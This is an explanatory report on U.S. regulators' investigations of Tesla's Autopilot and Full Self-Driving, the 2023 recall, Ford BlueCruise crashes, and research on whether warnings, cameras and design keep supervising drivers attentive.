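NHTSA also wanted to know whether Autopilot was unusual. In September 2021, it wrote to General Motors requesting crash reports, miles driven with the system on, and details of how the cars monitored their drivers, for a "comparative analysis" of Level 2 systems (NHTSA, 2021). *In Tesla Autopilot Investigation, Federal Regulators Ask Other Automakers for Their Data* (Barry, 2021) lists twelve companies that received such letters, including BMW, Ford, Honda, Toyota and Volkswagen. NHTSA staff also drove some of the competing cars.

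The regulator concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined a weak check on the driver with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. Either feature might be tolerable without the other. A driver has to stay involved if the car steers only gently and only on certain roads, but a car that does nearly everything gives the driver more opportunity to stop watching, so it needs a better way to detect inattention.

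Autopilot's steering design made this worse. When drivers tried to adjust the car's position themselves, perhaps to leave more room beside a truck, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. Tesla's design gave drivers a reason not to steer. It also helps to explain the accidental overrides, because even a brief correction could switch off Autosteer until the driver turned it back on.

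NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it had declared outside the scope of its 2017 inquiry. Like Hart at the NTSB, it thought the name could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and it noted that other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". This concern is plausible but is the least well supported part of the comparison, because the agency published no evidence of what the drivers in these crashes had believed about the system or whether the name had influenced them.

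NHTSA published no scores for the other carmakers' systems either, so outsiders cannot check how large the gap was. Much of the detail came from the companies and remains confidential. Ford (2021) told NHTSA that it had found no crashes resulting from the use of its Level 2 systems in more than 1.3 million cars. It credited stricter limits than Tesla's on speed, steering force and how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel.

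Ford's design may well have been safer, but its count of zero such crashes is weak evidence of that, because the company would have had trouble finding them. Its cars did not record how far they had travelled with the system on, and the data they routinely sent wirelessly could not show that a crash had involved it. Ford relied on sources such as complaints, lawsuits and news reports. It also told NHTSA about one crash allegation from September 2021 that was still under investigation.

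NHTSA recognised this problem with comparing crash reports, but judged that Tesla's ability to collect data wirelessly did not fully explain why its reports differed from other companies'. The agency also examined how long each hazard was visible and whether the driver could reasonably have avoided the crash.

### The drivers who braked in time

The finding that 82 percent braked late or not at all does not measure how common inattention is among people using Autopilot, because a study of crashes leaves out drivers who avoided one. If attentive drivers always stopped for a parked fire truck and inattentive drivers never did, every driver in the crash records would have been inattentive, whether half of all Autopilot users looked away from the road or only one in a thousand.

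We also can't determine from the review how much of the inattention Autopilot caused. Drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones and run into stopped vehicles. To measure the effect of automation, NHTSA would have needed a similar set of crashes by Teslas under manual control, with the same measurements of visibility and braking. If those drivers had missed equally visible hazards just as often, the case that Autopilot made drivers less attentive would be much weaker. The agency published no such comparison. It also lacked a reliable crash rate per mile, because Tesla does not learn of every crash that happens with Autopilot on.

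NHTSA could show that Tesla's check was inadequate without either of these. The check was supposed to identify drivers who had stopped supervising, but in crash after crash, drivers had passed it and then failed to respond to something in plain view. The crash records alone do not give the check's failure rate, since they also omit every driver who resumed supervising in time because of a warning. But there is an obvious reason for the failures, which is that drivers could satisfy the check by resting a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. That flaw would have remained even if many warnings had worked.

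Whether the resulting risk was "unreasonable" is partly a matter of judgement, and the lack of a crash rate matters more here. A few hundred crashes among two million cars could be a serious problem or a small one, depending on how far the cars had driven and how many crashes Autopilot had prevented. NHTSA judged that these crashes were avoidable and that the misuse behind them was foreseeable, which can be enough to establish a defect under the legal principle it had cited in 2017.

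After seven weeks of meetings with NHTSA about its tentative conclusions, Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was acting voluntarily to resolve the case, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". When NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024, it cited Tesla's concession about Autopilot's controls in that filing as agreement with its own findings and did not mention Tesla's objection. The agency also had doubts about the repair, and on the same day it opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

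## Did Tesla's 2023 recall solve the problem of inattentive drivers?

The recall probably did not solve the problem. Tesla has updated almost all the recalled cars, but NHTSA soon doubted that the new software did enough. The inquiry it opened in April 2024 appears to be ongoing. The agency has since begun investigating Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for mistakes that the driver is supposed to catch. In 2026 people were still posting videos of drivers who seemed to be asleep in moving Teslas.

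### What the recall changed

In its recall filing, Tesla wrote that "the prominence and scope of the feature's controls may not be sufficient" to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer. "Controls" here means the alerts, checks and restrictions meant to keep drivers involved. Tesla estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled cars had the defect, which was in every version of the Autosteer software before the recall.

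According to the filing, misuse could lead to a crash if drivers were not ready to intervene, did not notice that Autosteer was off, or did not realise they were using it in conditions it handled badly. These three problems match the main groups in NHTSA's crash review, which were frontal collisions, accidental overrides and loss of traction.

Tesla's remedy was a free software update that varied with each car's hardware. Tesla planned to start sending it wirelessly on or shortly after 12 December 2023. One change made the visual alerts more prominent, which might help a driver who had overlooked a small message but would have done little for the driver in Williston, who responded to every warning and still did not see the truck. Tesla also made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, which should reduce confusion about whether it is steering.

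The update added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways, or approached traffic controls. Tesla did not promise to block Autosteer on unsuitable roads, which the NTSB had been asking for since 2017. Drivers who passed the checks could therefore still use it on roads with cross traffic, like those in Williston and Delray Beach.

Finally, the recall would suspend drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility for driving. Tesla already had a temporary version of this penalty, its "three strikes" rule. The new suspension can deter only lapses that the car detects, and Tesla did not specify in the filing how many lapses would trigger it or how long it would last.

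Tesla had found only nine warranty claims that might relate to the defect, while NHTSA had counted 467 relevant crashes. The difference is unsurprising, because a driver who stops watching the road has no reason to take the car in for repair.

The update spread quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated or otherwise cleared 1,821,966 cars, or 90 percent, by the end of March 2024. By the end of 2025 the total was 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, which left fewer than 24,000. But these figures don't measure whether drivers paid more attention.

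### Doubts about the remedy

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 on 25 April 2024 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. By then it had identified 20 crashes of the three relevant kinds in cars with the new software. The agency had also tested some updated cars and was concerned by the preliminary results, which it did not publish.

Tesla had told NHTSA that owners had to opt into part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency did not specify which part. An optional safeguard is weak protection against misuse, because the drivers who most need it are probably the least likely to choose it. The completion figures may also overstate how many drivers were using the whole remedy, since a car could have the new software with that part switched off.

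NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left other updates out of the recall when they seemed to address the same problems. A manufacturer must report a safety defect and its progress in fixing it, so the public can follow a recall, but it can introduce and later withdraw an ordinary update with much less scrutiny.

The 20 crashes are weaker evidence of the recall's failure than they first appear. NHTSA recorded no injuries in them, and the number may be consistent with a fall in the crash rate. The agency's supplemental set contained 216 crashes in the same three categories in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes occurred in the four and a half months after the recall began, or fewer than five a month.

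That comparison is too rough to show that the recall greatly reduced crashes, though. Many cars did not receive the update until weeks or months after December, and crash reports can arrive late. The 20 crashes were also only those NHTSA had identified when it opened the query, whereas the earlier figure came from a completed review. They are enough to show that the remedy did not eliminate these crashes, but not to show whether crashes became less common.

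By early December 2026 the query had apparently been open for more than 31 months, with no reported result. NHTSA's target is eight months. The agency had therefore neither accepted the remedy as adequate nor required Tesla to replace it.

### Warnings in fog and glare

The recall addressed how a Tesla monitors its driver's attention. NHTSA's longest-running FSD inquiry is about whether the car warns its driver when the system is performing poorly.

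In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and alert the driver. Such a warning could help even a careful driver, who can see fog or low sun through the windscreen but cannot tell how much it impairs the cameras.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24-031 in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA also found crashes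 in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A driver can do little with a late alert. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver brakes at 0.8 g after reacting. The table compares a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake with one who takes three seconds, as the Uber safety driver did after a routine alert. The figures are illustrative, not reconstructions of the crashes NHTSA is investigating.

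| Alert before impact | Impact speed if the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds | Impact speed if the driver brakes after 3 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 70 mph | 70 mph |
| 2 seconds | 61 mph | 70 mph |
| 3 seconds | 35 mph | 70 mph |
| 4 seconds | Stops in time | 49 mph |
| 5 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An alert one second before impact wouldn't help either driver, because only someone already watching and about to brake could react in time, and that person hardly needs it. If the vehicle ahead is moving, the gap closes more slowly and the driver has more time. But in fog or glare the driver may also see the vehicle late, so an early warning that the car's cameras are failing is especially important.

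Tesla's general answer is that FSD requires a fully attentive driver. This is partly convincing, because the standard for Level 2 systems does not guarantee drivers any notice before they must take over. But Tesla chose to build a warning system, and drivers may reasonably take silence to mean that the cameras are working. A warning that usually fails to sound in time could leave them worse prepared than no warning at all.

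Tesla started developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. When the agency upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla itself estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes and would have made no difference to the other six. Even in those three, the update would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

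Tesla has been more optimistic in public. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminated the loss of performance caused by glare. If that is right, it solves only part of the problem, because the agency is also concerned about airborne dust and similar obstructions.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving the system, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA was planning to analyse six more recent incidents. In 2025 it opened a separate investigation into why Tesla was apparently not reporting crashes promptly, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

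NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis was still under way in September 2026. If the agency meets its usual target of eighteen months, it will finish around September 2027.

### Red lights and rail crossings

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another FSD inquiry, into cars that broke traffic laws. It covered about 2.88 million Teslas and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars had run red lights or moved into lanes going the wrong way. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Four of those six crashes caused injuries.

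These cases can occur even in good visibility. A supervisor can see a red light from far away and still have little time to correct the car, because she cannot tell that it will not stop until it fails to slow down. At 45 mph, a car braking gently at 3 m/s² has to start about 67 metres before the stop line, while a car braking hard at 0.8 g can start about 26 metres before it. The car travels the 41 metres between those points in two seconds, and in that time the supervisor has to notice that it is not slowing and press the brake pedal.

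Mistakes at railway crossings can have severe consequences. Shortly before the inquiry opened, Senator Markey's office published a letter urging NHTSA to investigate how FSD behaved at these crossings. The letter cited an NBC News report that at least six owners had crashed or nearly crashed at them while using the system. NHTSA said it would examine crossings as part of the inquiry.

NHTSA later questioned Tesla about "Mad Max", a speed profile for FSD, after drivers reported that cars using it routinely sped, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Safety Math Draws Senate Demand for NHTSA Review* (2026). Speeding is a different problem from inattention because a driver may be watching closely and be happy for the car to speed, so attention checks will not correct it. Higher speeds also leave the driver less time to correct any other mistake the car makes.

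Tesla did not immediately respond to the announcement of the inquiry, but Xinhua reported that the company had updated the software that week. The preliminary evaluation was still open in June 2026, when it reached NHTSA's eight-month target for completion.

### Looser checks and sleeping drivers

While NHTSA was concluding that Autopilot's checks were too weak, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was considering relaxing them for some FSD users. A Twitter user had suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience should not get alerts to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, and NHTSA looked into the plan (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*). Later that year, the agency asked Tesla about a hands-free mode that seemed to require less monitoring than usual (Hawkins, *Tesla scolded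 for hands-free Autopilot mode that could lead to 'driver inattention'*).

Research on automation complacency suggests that experienced drivers need the wheel alerts at least as much as new ones, because someone who has watched a system work for 10,000 miles may have become worse at watching it. The argument for exempting experienced drivers is that they know the system and its limits. Removing the alerts is easier to defend if the car has a better way to check attention, such as a camera that looks for signs that the driver is watching the road.

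Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but some drivers told NBC News that they had defeated it by wearing sunglasses or blocking its view, according to the Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). NBC also found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, about NBC's investigation in September 2026.

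These videos can't show how common the problem is. People choose what to film and post, some clips may be staged, and 43 is a tiny number beside the millions of Teslas on the road. A short clip may also end before the car responds. Carscoops, reporting on one of several such videos in 2026, could not tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, which makes it harder to judge any particular safeguard. Still, if even some of the clips are genuine, the checks do not reliably stop people from falling asleep while the car drives.

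Krishnamoorthi also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Tesla reportedly introduced in software version 2025.32.3. He accepted that it might be reasonable to suggest driver assistance to an alert person who had briefly drifted out of lane, but not to someone who had just shown signs of being unable to supervise it.

It would be safer for the message to advise a drowsy driver to stop and rest, with automation at most helping her to reach a safe place. FSD might keep the car in its lane when a drowsy person driving manually may leave the road within seconds. But the driver also has to catch FSD's mistakes, which a drowsy person does badly, and FSD might make it easier for her to fall asleep by leaving her with less to do.

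In the letter, the House Democrat asked whether NHTSA had tested the cabin camera with its view obstructed or with drivers wearing sunglasses and hats. The lawmaker also asked what evidence would convince the agency that Tesla's monitoring was defective, and requested a reply by 30 September. Tesla, NHTSA and the Transportation Department did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Tesla has said drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, but many drivers say the systems let them take their hands off for long periods.

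### The crash into a house in Katy

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told police he had been using FSD, so early headlines presented the crash as a possible system failure.

The car's data only partly support that account. In preliminary findings published on 15 July, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that Butler had engaged FSD, but reported that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, and the car went straight on.

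Tesla had given a similar explanation within days. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving work, said that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the impact. Musk added that FSD "drives slowly through neighbourhood streets", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

It is much less clear why Butler pressed the pedal. According to an arrest affidavit described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he said he had been making a food delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". He denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. He did not touch the brake in the minute before the crash. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family sued Tesla.

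If Butler did lose consciousness, investigators would need more than the accelerator data. They would have to establish whether the car's monitoring system detected that he had stopped supervising, and how it responded. They would also have to consider whether a car should accelerate when the pedal is fully pressed but the driver is unresponsive and the road is about to end. He may instead have been awake and pressed the wrong pedal, in which case better attention checks might not have helped. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not address these possibilities.

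The electronics may instead have registered a command Butler never gave. The Harris County Sheriff's Office found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction, according to ABC13 Houston's *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother* (2026). In December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas because it found no evidence that the alleged electronics flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed, according to Lee-Jones's *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (2026). That decision was not about the Katy crash, but it makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

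The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its final report should take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, so it should appear between mid-2027 and mid-2028. NHTSA is also examining the crash, as one of 46 special investigations it has opened over the past decade into Teslas using driver assistance.

The Katy findings are a reason for caution about newer cases. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on federal records of those crashes. Redactions limit what the public can learn from the records. An entry stating only that FSD was engaged would also have been accurate for the Katy crash, but it would not have mentioned the accelerator.

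## Can warnings, cameras and better design keep a supervising driver attentive?

Warnings and cameras can bring a driver's hands back to the wheel and her eyes back to the road, but they don't ensure she will act when the automation fails. In one test-track study, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. In two fatal Ford crashes in 2024, software that tracked the drivers' eyes with a camera rated both drivers attentive just before impact. Limiting where and how fast a system can drive makes safety depend less on catching lapses, but the driver still has to supervise within those limits.

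### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, much as in the Culver City crash. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes ahead and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object, despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits.

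The researchers concluded that a driver has to look at a threat and also understand that she needs to act. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. That this happened at all matters more than the exact percentage, which could easily be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent with only 76 drivers. People may also be more trusting on a closed track, and not everyone would brake for a garbage bag.

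The simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* concluded that people are generally unsuited to spotting a malfunction by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. It recommended that the car warn drivers of a possible malfunction before the car enters a bend. Such a warning would help with failures the car can predict, but not with an obstacle it has failed to recognise.

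Cars can monitor a driver's hands and eyes, but they can only infer whether the driver is ready to act. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

| What matters | How a car checks it | What the check misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands | Sensors for turning force or touch on the wheel | A driver who holds the wheel while looking elsewhere |
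| Eyes | A camera that tracks the eyes or head | A driver who faces the road but is thinking about something else, or is looking at an object in front of her |
| Readiness to act | No direct measure; the car infers it from hands, eyes and responses to alerts | A driver who sees the hazard but expects the car to respond |

Drivers can also deliberately defeat checks on hands and eyes.

### What drivers learn in a month

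Field studies show that drivers can become less attentive as they get used to a system. In an early study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

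In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 29 other drivers, who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Analysts reviewed video for distractions such as handling a phone, eating or using the centre screen. Two of the three groups were more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second two weeks than in the first two. The third was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

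The groups used different versions of Volvo's software. One update made the automated steering drop out less often. A later one, which only the third group had, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The stronger warnings evidently did not keep that group attentive, but they may still have helped, because the groups differed in other ways, including their training. The researchers emphasised the benefits of the automation to the third group and told the other two more about its limits. Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software explained the differences. The NTSB has since made a stronger claim, citing his team's research as showing that longer periods of automated steering lead to more distraction.

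Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they used it mainly on quiet stretches of road, light traffic may explain some of the extra distraction. The researchers reduced this problem by analysing only driving on limited-access roads at more than 25 mph, but they could not eliminate it without telling people when to use the system.

The study by Mueller and colleagues shows more clearly how drivers adapt to warnings. In it, 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car checked steering force but did not yet use its cabin camera to monitor drivers on Autopilot. As in earlier Teslas, a driver who ignored the first visual alert got increasingly insistent ones. If the driver ignored those too, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

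Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. About half the time, they already had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually responded by nudging the wheel, after about three seconds on average, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024).

Over the month, first alerts became 26 percent more common, while escalations beyond the first alert fell by 64 percent, IIHS reported. Video showed the drivers spending more time looking away from the road and doing other things, so the drop in escalations did not mean they had become more attentive. They had learned how long they could do this before an alert began and how to stop it quickly.

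The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, so the percentages may not apply to Tesla owners generally. Mueller and colleagues concluded that if drivers learn a system's rules this quickly, stricter rules could teach them better habits. But it is hard to find a rule that drivers can satisfy only by supervising the car.

### The case for vigilant drivers

Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached the much more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that drivers maintained "functional vigilance". They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified more than 8,600 "tricky situations". Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 percent of these and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent. The researchers recorded no slow responses or missed hazards, according to Slashdot's *MIT Study*.

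The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* argued that this fell well short of proving Autopilot safe. One problem is that the researchers found their cases by starting with disengagements. A driver who does not notice a hazard has no reason to disengage Autopilot, so this method was likely to miss the failures that matter most.

The cars in the study covered 323,384 miles, 34.8 percent of them on Autopilot. Drivers met a tricky situation about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, so they were often reminded that Autopilot needed supervision. People supervise less well when failures are rare, so drivers who handle everyday problems well may still miss a stopped truck after months without encountering one.

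### What Ford's camera recorded

BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, which Ford calls Blue Zones. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the software issued an alert if the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, then escalated the alerts and eventually slowed the car. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes of this model that happened eight days apart.

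| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed | 75 mph; limit 70 mph | 72 mph; limit 45 mph in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A stationary Honda, killing its driver | A stationary Hyundai, which it pushed into a Toyota; both drivers died |
| Last recorded alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
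| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Mostly on the centre screen, with three brief glances at the road | On the road throughout |
| Software's assessment in those 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one. None of his glances at the road lasted more than 0.4 seconds, but 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer, so the software treated his glances at the screen as separate, acceptable lapses.

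Drivers can miss a hazard even if they only glance away briefly. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars' safety, calls for an alert when a driver looks away for three seconds straight, or when repeated glances away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count, and none of the San Antonio driver's final glances would have been long enough.

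Even a stricter timer might not have saved the Honda's driver. When the Ford gave its last alert, eight seconds before impact, it was about 270 metres from the Honda. Braking at 0.8 g, it needed about 71 metres to stop, so its driver had nearly six seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. He later told Ford he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He must have looked up to clear the alert, but he was looking at the screen again within three seconds. The alert briefly drew his eyes back to the road but did not get him to resume supervising.

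In Philadelphia, the software may have recorded that the driver was watching the road when the driver was looking at a phone. A camera image from two seconds before the crash shows the driver facing forward and holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone, and the software consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield.

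The board concluded that the driver was probably using her phone, but investigators could not examine its data. She had also been drinking, and the board thought cannabis might have worsened her impairment. If she was looking at the road but too impaired to respond, a more accurate eye tracker would not have helped. Ford had not designed the camera system to detect impairment or drowsiness.

At these speeds, the driver was nearly the only safeguard. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, unless the sensors had previously detected them moving. The company worried that the car would mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles and brake without cause. Uber had made a similar trade-off, leaving hard braking to its safety drivers because of false alarms. Ford did not tell owners about the 65 mph threshold in its manual.

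Automatic emergency braking could still respond in principle, but only when the camera and radar combined gave the highest level of confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away, and with the lowest confidence. The software requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second.

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment, along with distraction from overreliance and misuse. The board made six new recommendations to NHTSA, the Transportation Department and Ford. It asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems that detect accumulated short glances, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and alert drivers soon enough to limit how long they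 look away. It asked Ford to make the same improvements in its new cars.

The board also wanted Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding. Ford's speed-limiting cruise control was optional, and drivers could set it as much as 20 mph above the limit. The other recommendations covered crash data, automatic crash reporting to manufacturers, and federal design guidelines for Level 2 systems.

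Ford said BlueCruise had no quality defects or equipment failures, according to Collision Repair Mag. That may be true, but the board criticized the design. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reported that Ford also promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". NHTSA was still doing its own investigation of BlueCruise at the time.

### Rating the safeguards

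IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems nine days after the Philadelphia crash. It rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The table shows some results from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. "Cooperative steering" means a driver can adjust the car's position in its lane without switching off the automated steering.

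| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Cooperative steering | Safety features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |
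| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |

IIHS tested Tesla's software from before the December 2023 recall, so these ratings do not measure whether the recall worked. They also apply only to the model years tested.

Ford's two systems scored best for driver monitoring, although BlueCruise was in use in both fatal crashes. When IIHS engineers covered the camera or the driver's face, the Fords issued alerts immediately, but they did not detect that the driver was holding a foam block about the size of a phone. BlueCruise's overall rating was poor in part because of its low score for safety features, which depends partly on whether drivers can switch off emergency braking. The NTSB raised the same concern two years later.

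To earn a good score from IIHS for attention reminders, a car must give both a visual and an audible or physical alert within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. It can meet that standard and still miss a dangerous glance, since a car at 70 mph travels more than 300 metres in ten seconds. The standard is better suited to stopping long lapses and deliberate misuse than to preventing a crash like the one in San Antonio, where the driver kept glancing up.

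The ratings show that manufacturers could improve their systems without waiting for new technology. No system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each. IIHS thought some fixes might need only a simple software update.

### Keeping the driver involved

Carmakers can give drivers more to do instead of detecting inattention after it begins. Drivers use their eyes to guide their hands when they steer, and automated steering breaks that connection. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes earlier research in which people drove less steadily after taking over from automatic steering. Cooperative steering might reduce this problem by letting the driver keep making small corrections.

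Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla cars. Those whose systems stayed on when they steered were 40 to 48 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. She suggested that people may be reluctant to intervene if they then have to keep switching the system back on. NHTSA had objected to Autopilot's steering for much the same reason.

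This is evidence only of what owners say they would do. In another survey, CBS News reported, 53 percent of Super Cruise users and 42 percent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12 percent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Of the three systems, only ProPILOT Assist has cooperative steering, but brand names, advertising and the kinds of people who buy each car could also explain the gap.

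BlueCruise allowed cooperative steering, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it. Cooperative steering can't keep drivers involved if the system also lets them take their hands off the wheel. It is more likely to work in a system that requires hands on the wheel, but such a system lacks the convenience for which people buy hands-free driving.

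### Limiting the system

Ford allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, which it calls Blue Zones. This is the kind of safeguard the NTSB had wanted from Tesla, but both BlueCruise crashes happened on approved highways. The Philadelphia work zone had narrower lanes and a lower speed limit, but neither disabled the system.

Restrictions on speed would have been more relevant. At 45 mph, the Ford in Philadelphia would have had about 40 percent of the kinetic energy it had at 72 mph, and the NTSB concluded that its collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help. Ford allowed speeds of up to 80 mph in hands-free mode and 113 mph when the driver had to hold the wheel. The NTSB recommended guidelines tying a system's maximum speed to what all its safety features can handle.

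This principle seems better than relying on a camera alone, because it preserves a second safeguard when the driver fails. But it would make the systems less useful for long highway journeys, where many drivers want automation. A strict limit would rule out much of that use in cars whose emergency braking cannot handle stationary vehicles at highway speed. The NTSB noted that a recent federal standard for emergency braking covers the conditions of both crashes, so the trade-off may be less severe in future cars.

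### Removing the supervisor

More than a decade ago, Google gave up on a driving system that needed a person to supervise it. In 2012 and 2013 it had let employees try the system on highways while they watched the road. Knowing that Google was filming them was not enough to keep all of them attentive. Videos showed some using phones, putting on makeup and even falling asleep. John Krafcik, the chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that the company had decided instead to develop cars that would not need a person to take over.

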